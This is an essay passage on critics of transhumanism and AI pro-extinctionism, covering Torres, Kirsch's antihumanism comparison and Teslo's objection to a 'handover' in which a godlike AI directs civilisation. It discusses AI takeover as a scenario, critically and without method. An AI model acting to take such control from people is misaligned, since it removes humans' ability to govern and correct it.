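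Belfield replies to Torres's earlier criticism of longtermism by arguing that it leaves people free to decide against becoming posthuman, which in effect defends the coexistence view.

Altman doesn't directly answer the charge of pro-extinctionism in anything Torres quotes, but he comes close in a May 2026 post, where he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks he meant to calm people who were worried about layoffs, and contrasts the post with Altman's earlier remarks about the merge. If the post was about jobs, it doesn't settle what he thinks about replacing the species. It is also consistent with wanting to upload, since someone who believes he would survive uploading would call it a way of elevating people. Torres would answer that elevating people in this way doesn't keep the species alive, which is also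 true.

### Kirsch's less accusatory account

The critic Adam Kirsch covers some of the same people in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), but he treats their ideas mainly as a change in how people think and feel about being human. He sets transhumanists beside writers who would welcome the end of humanity for the sake of nature. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, calls these writers "Anthropocene antihumanists", after the proposed name for the period in which humans have changed the whole planet. They believe that humans have always been destroyers and that environmental reform is too little, too late.

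The two groups dislike each other's values. Transhumanists admire science and want far more of it, while antihumanists blame it for the damage. Yet both can be glad at the thought of a world without humans. The comparison makes transhumanists look less like plotters, because people can lose confidence in their species for many reasons without having an agenda.

The review also notes that it is somewhat unclear whether all the antihumanists hope for literal extinction or some only want present civilisation to collapse, and it finds no clear programme for bringing about either. Transhumanists can be just as vague about what would happen to unmodified humans. Kirsch's approach suits this vagueness, because he can describe a mood without deciding exactly what each person wants. Its weakness is that a mood alone has no practical effect. The antihumanists mostly write books, whereas some of the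 people Torres criticises have billions of dollars and employ thousands of engineers, so it is reasonable to examine their intentions with more suspicion.

### Losing control without dying out

The biotech writer Ruxandra Teslo moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that she overheard people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. She thinks this position is rare and that most people working on AI want humanity to survive, but she worries about what many of them regard as success.

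In the scenario called "handover", humans stay alive, and probably very comfortable, but a godlike AI decides where civilisation goes. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, what use people would be to one another, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to any of it. These questions would matter even if nobody died and posthumans were fond of humans.

Her criticism therefore applies even to people who pass the test about the bypass. People who hold the coexistence view can truthfully say they want humans to live on and still leave open who would be in charge. Torres makes a similar objection to the same plans, and says that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. Hardly anyone has asked them, but many might accept an AI takeover in exchange for a cure for cancer, so this is probably an exaggeration.

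In an open letter that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander also draws on the comparison with growing up, writing that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Teslo understands him to favour a version of handover in which people first make sure the AI is good and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. But this handover sounds more like childhood than the ban does. A child lives in a house run by people who know better and who look after her meals, health and bedtime. She puts up with it partly because she will one day have a house of her own. Under a permanent handover, humans would never gain that independence unless they became something the AI could treat as an equal.
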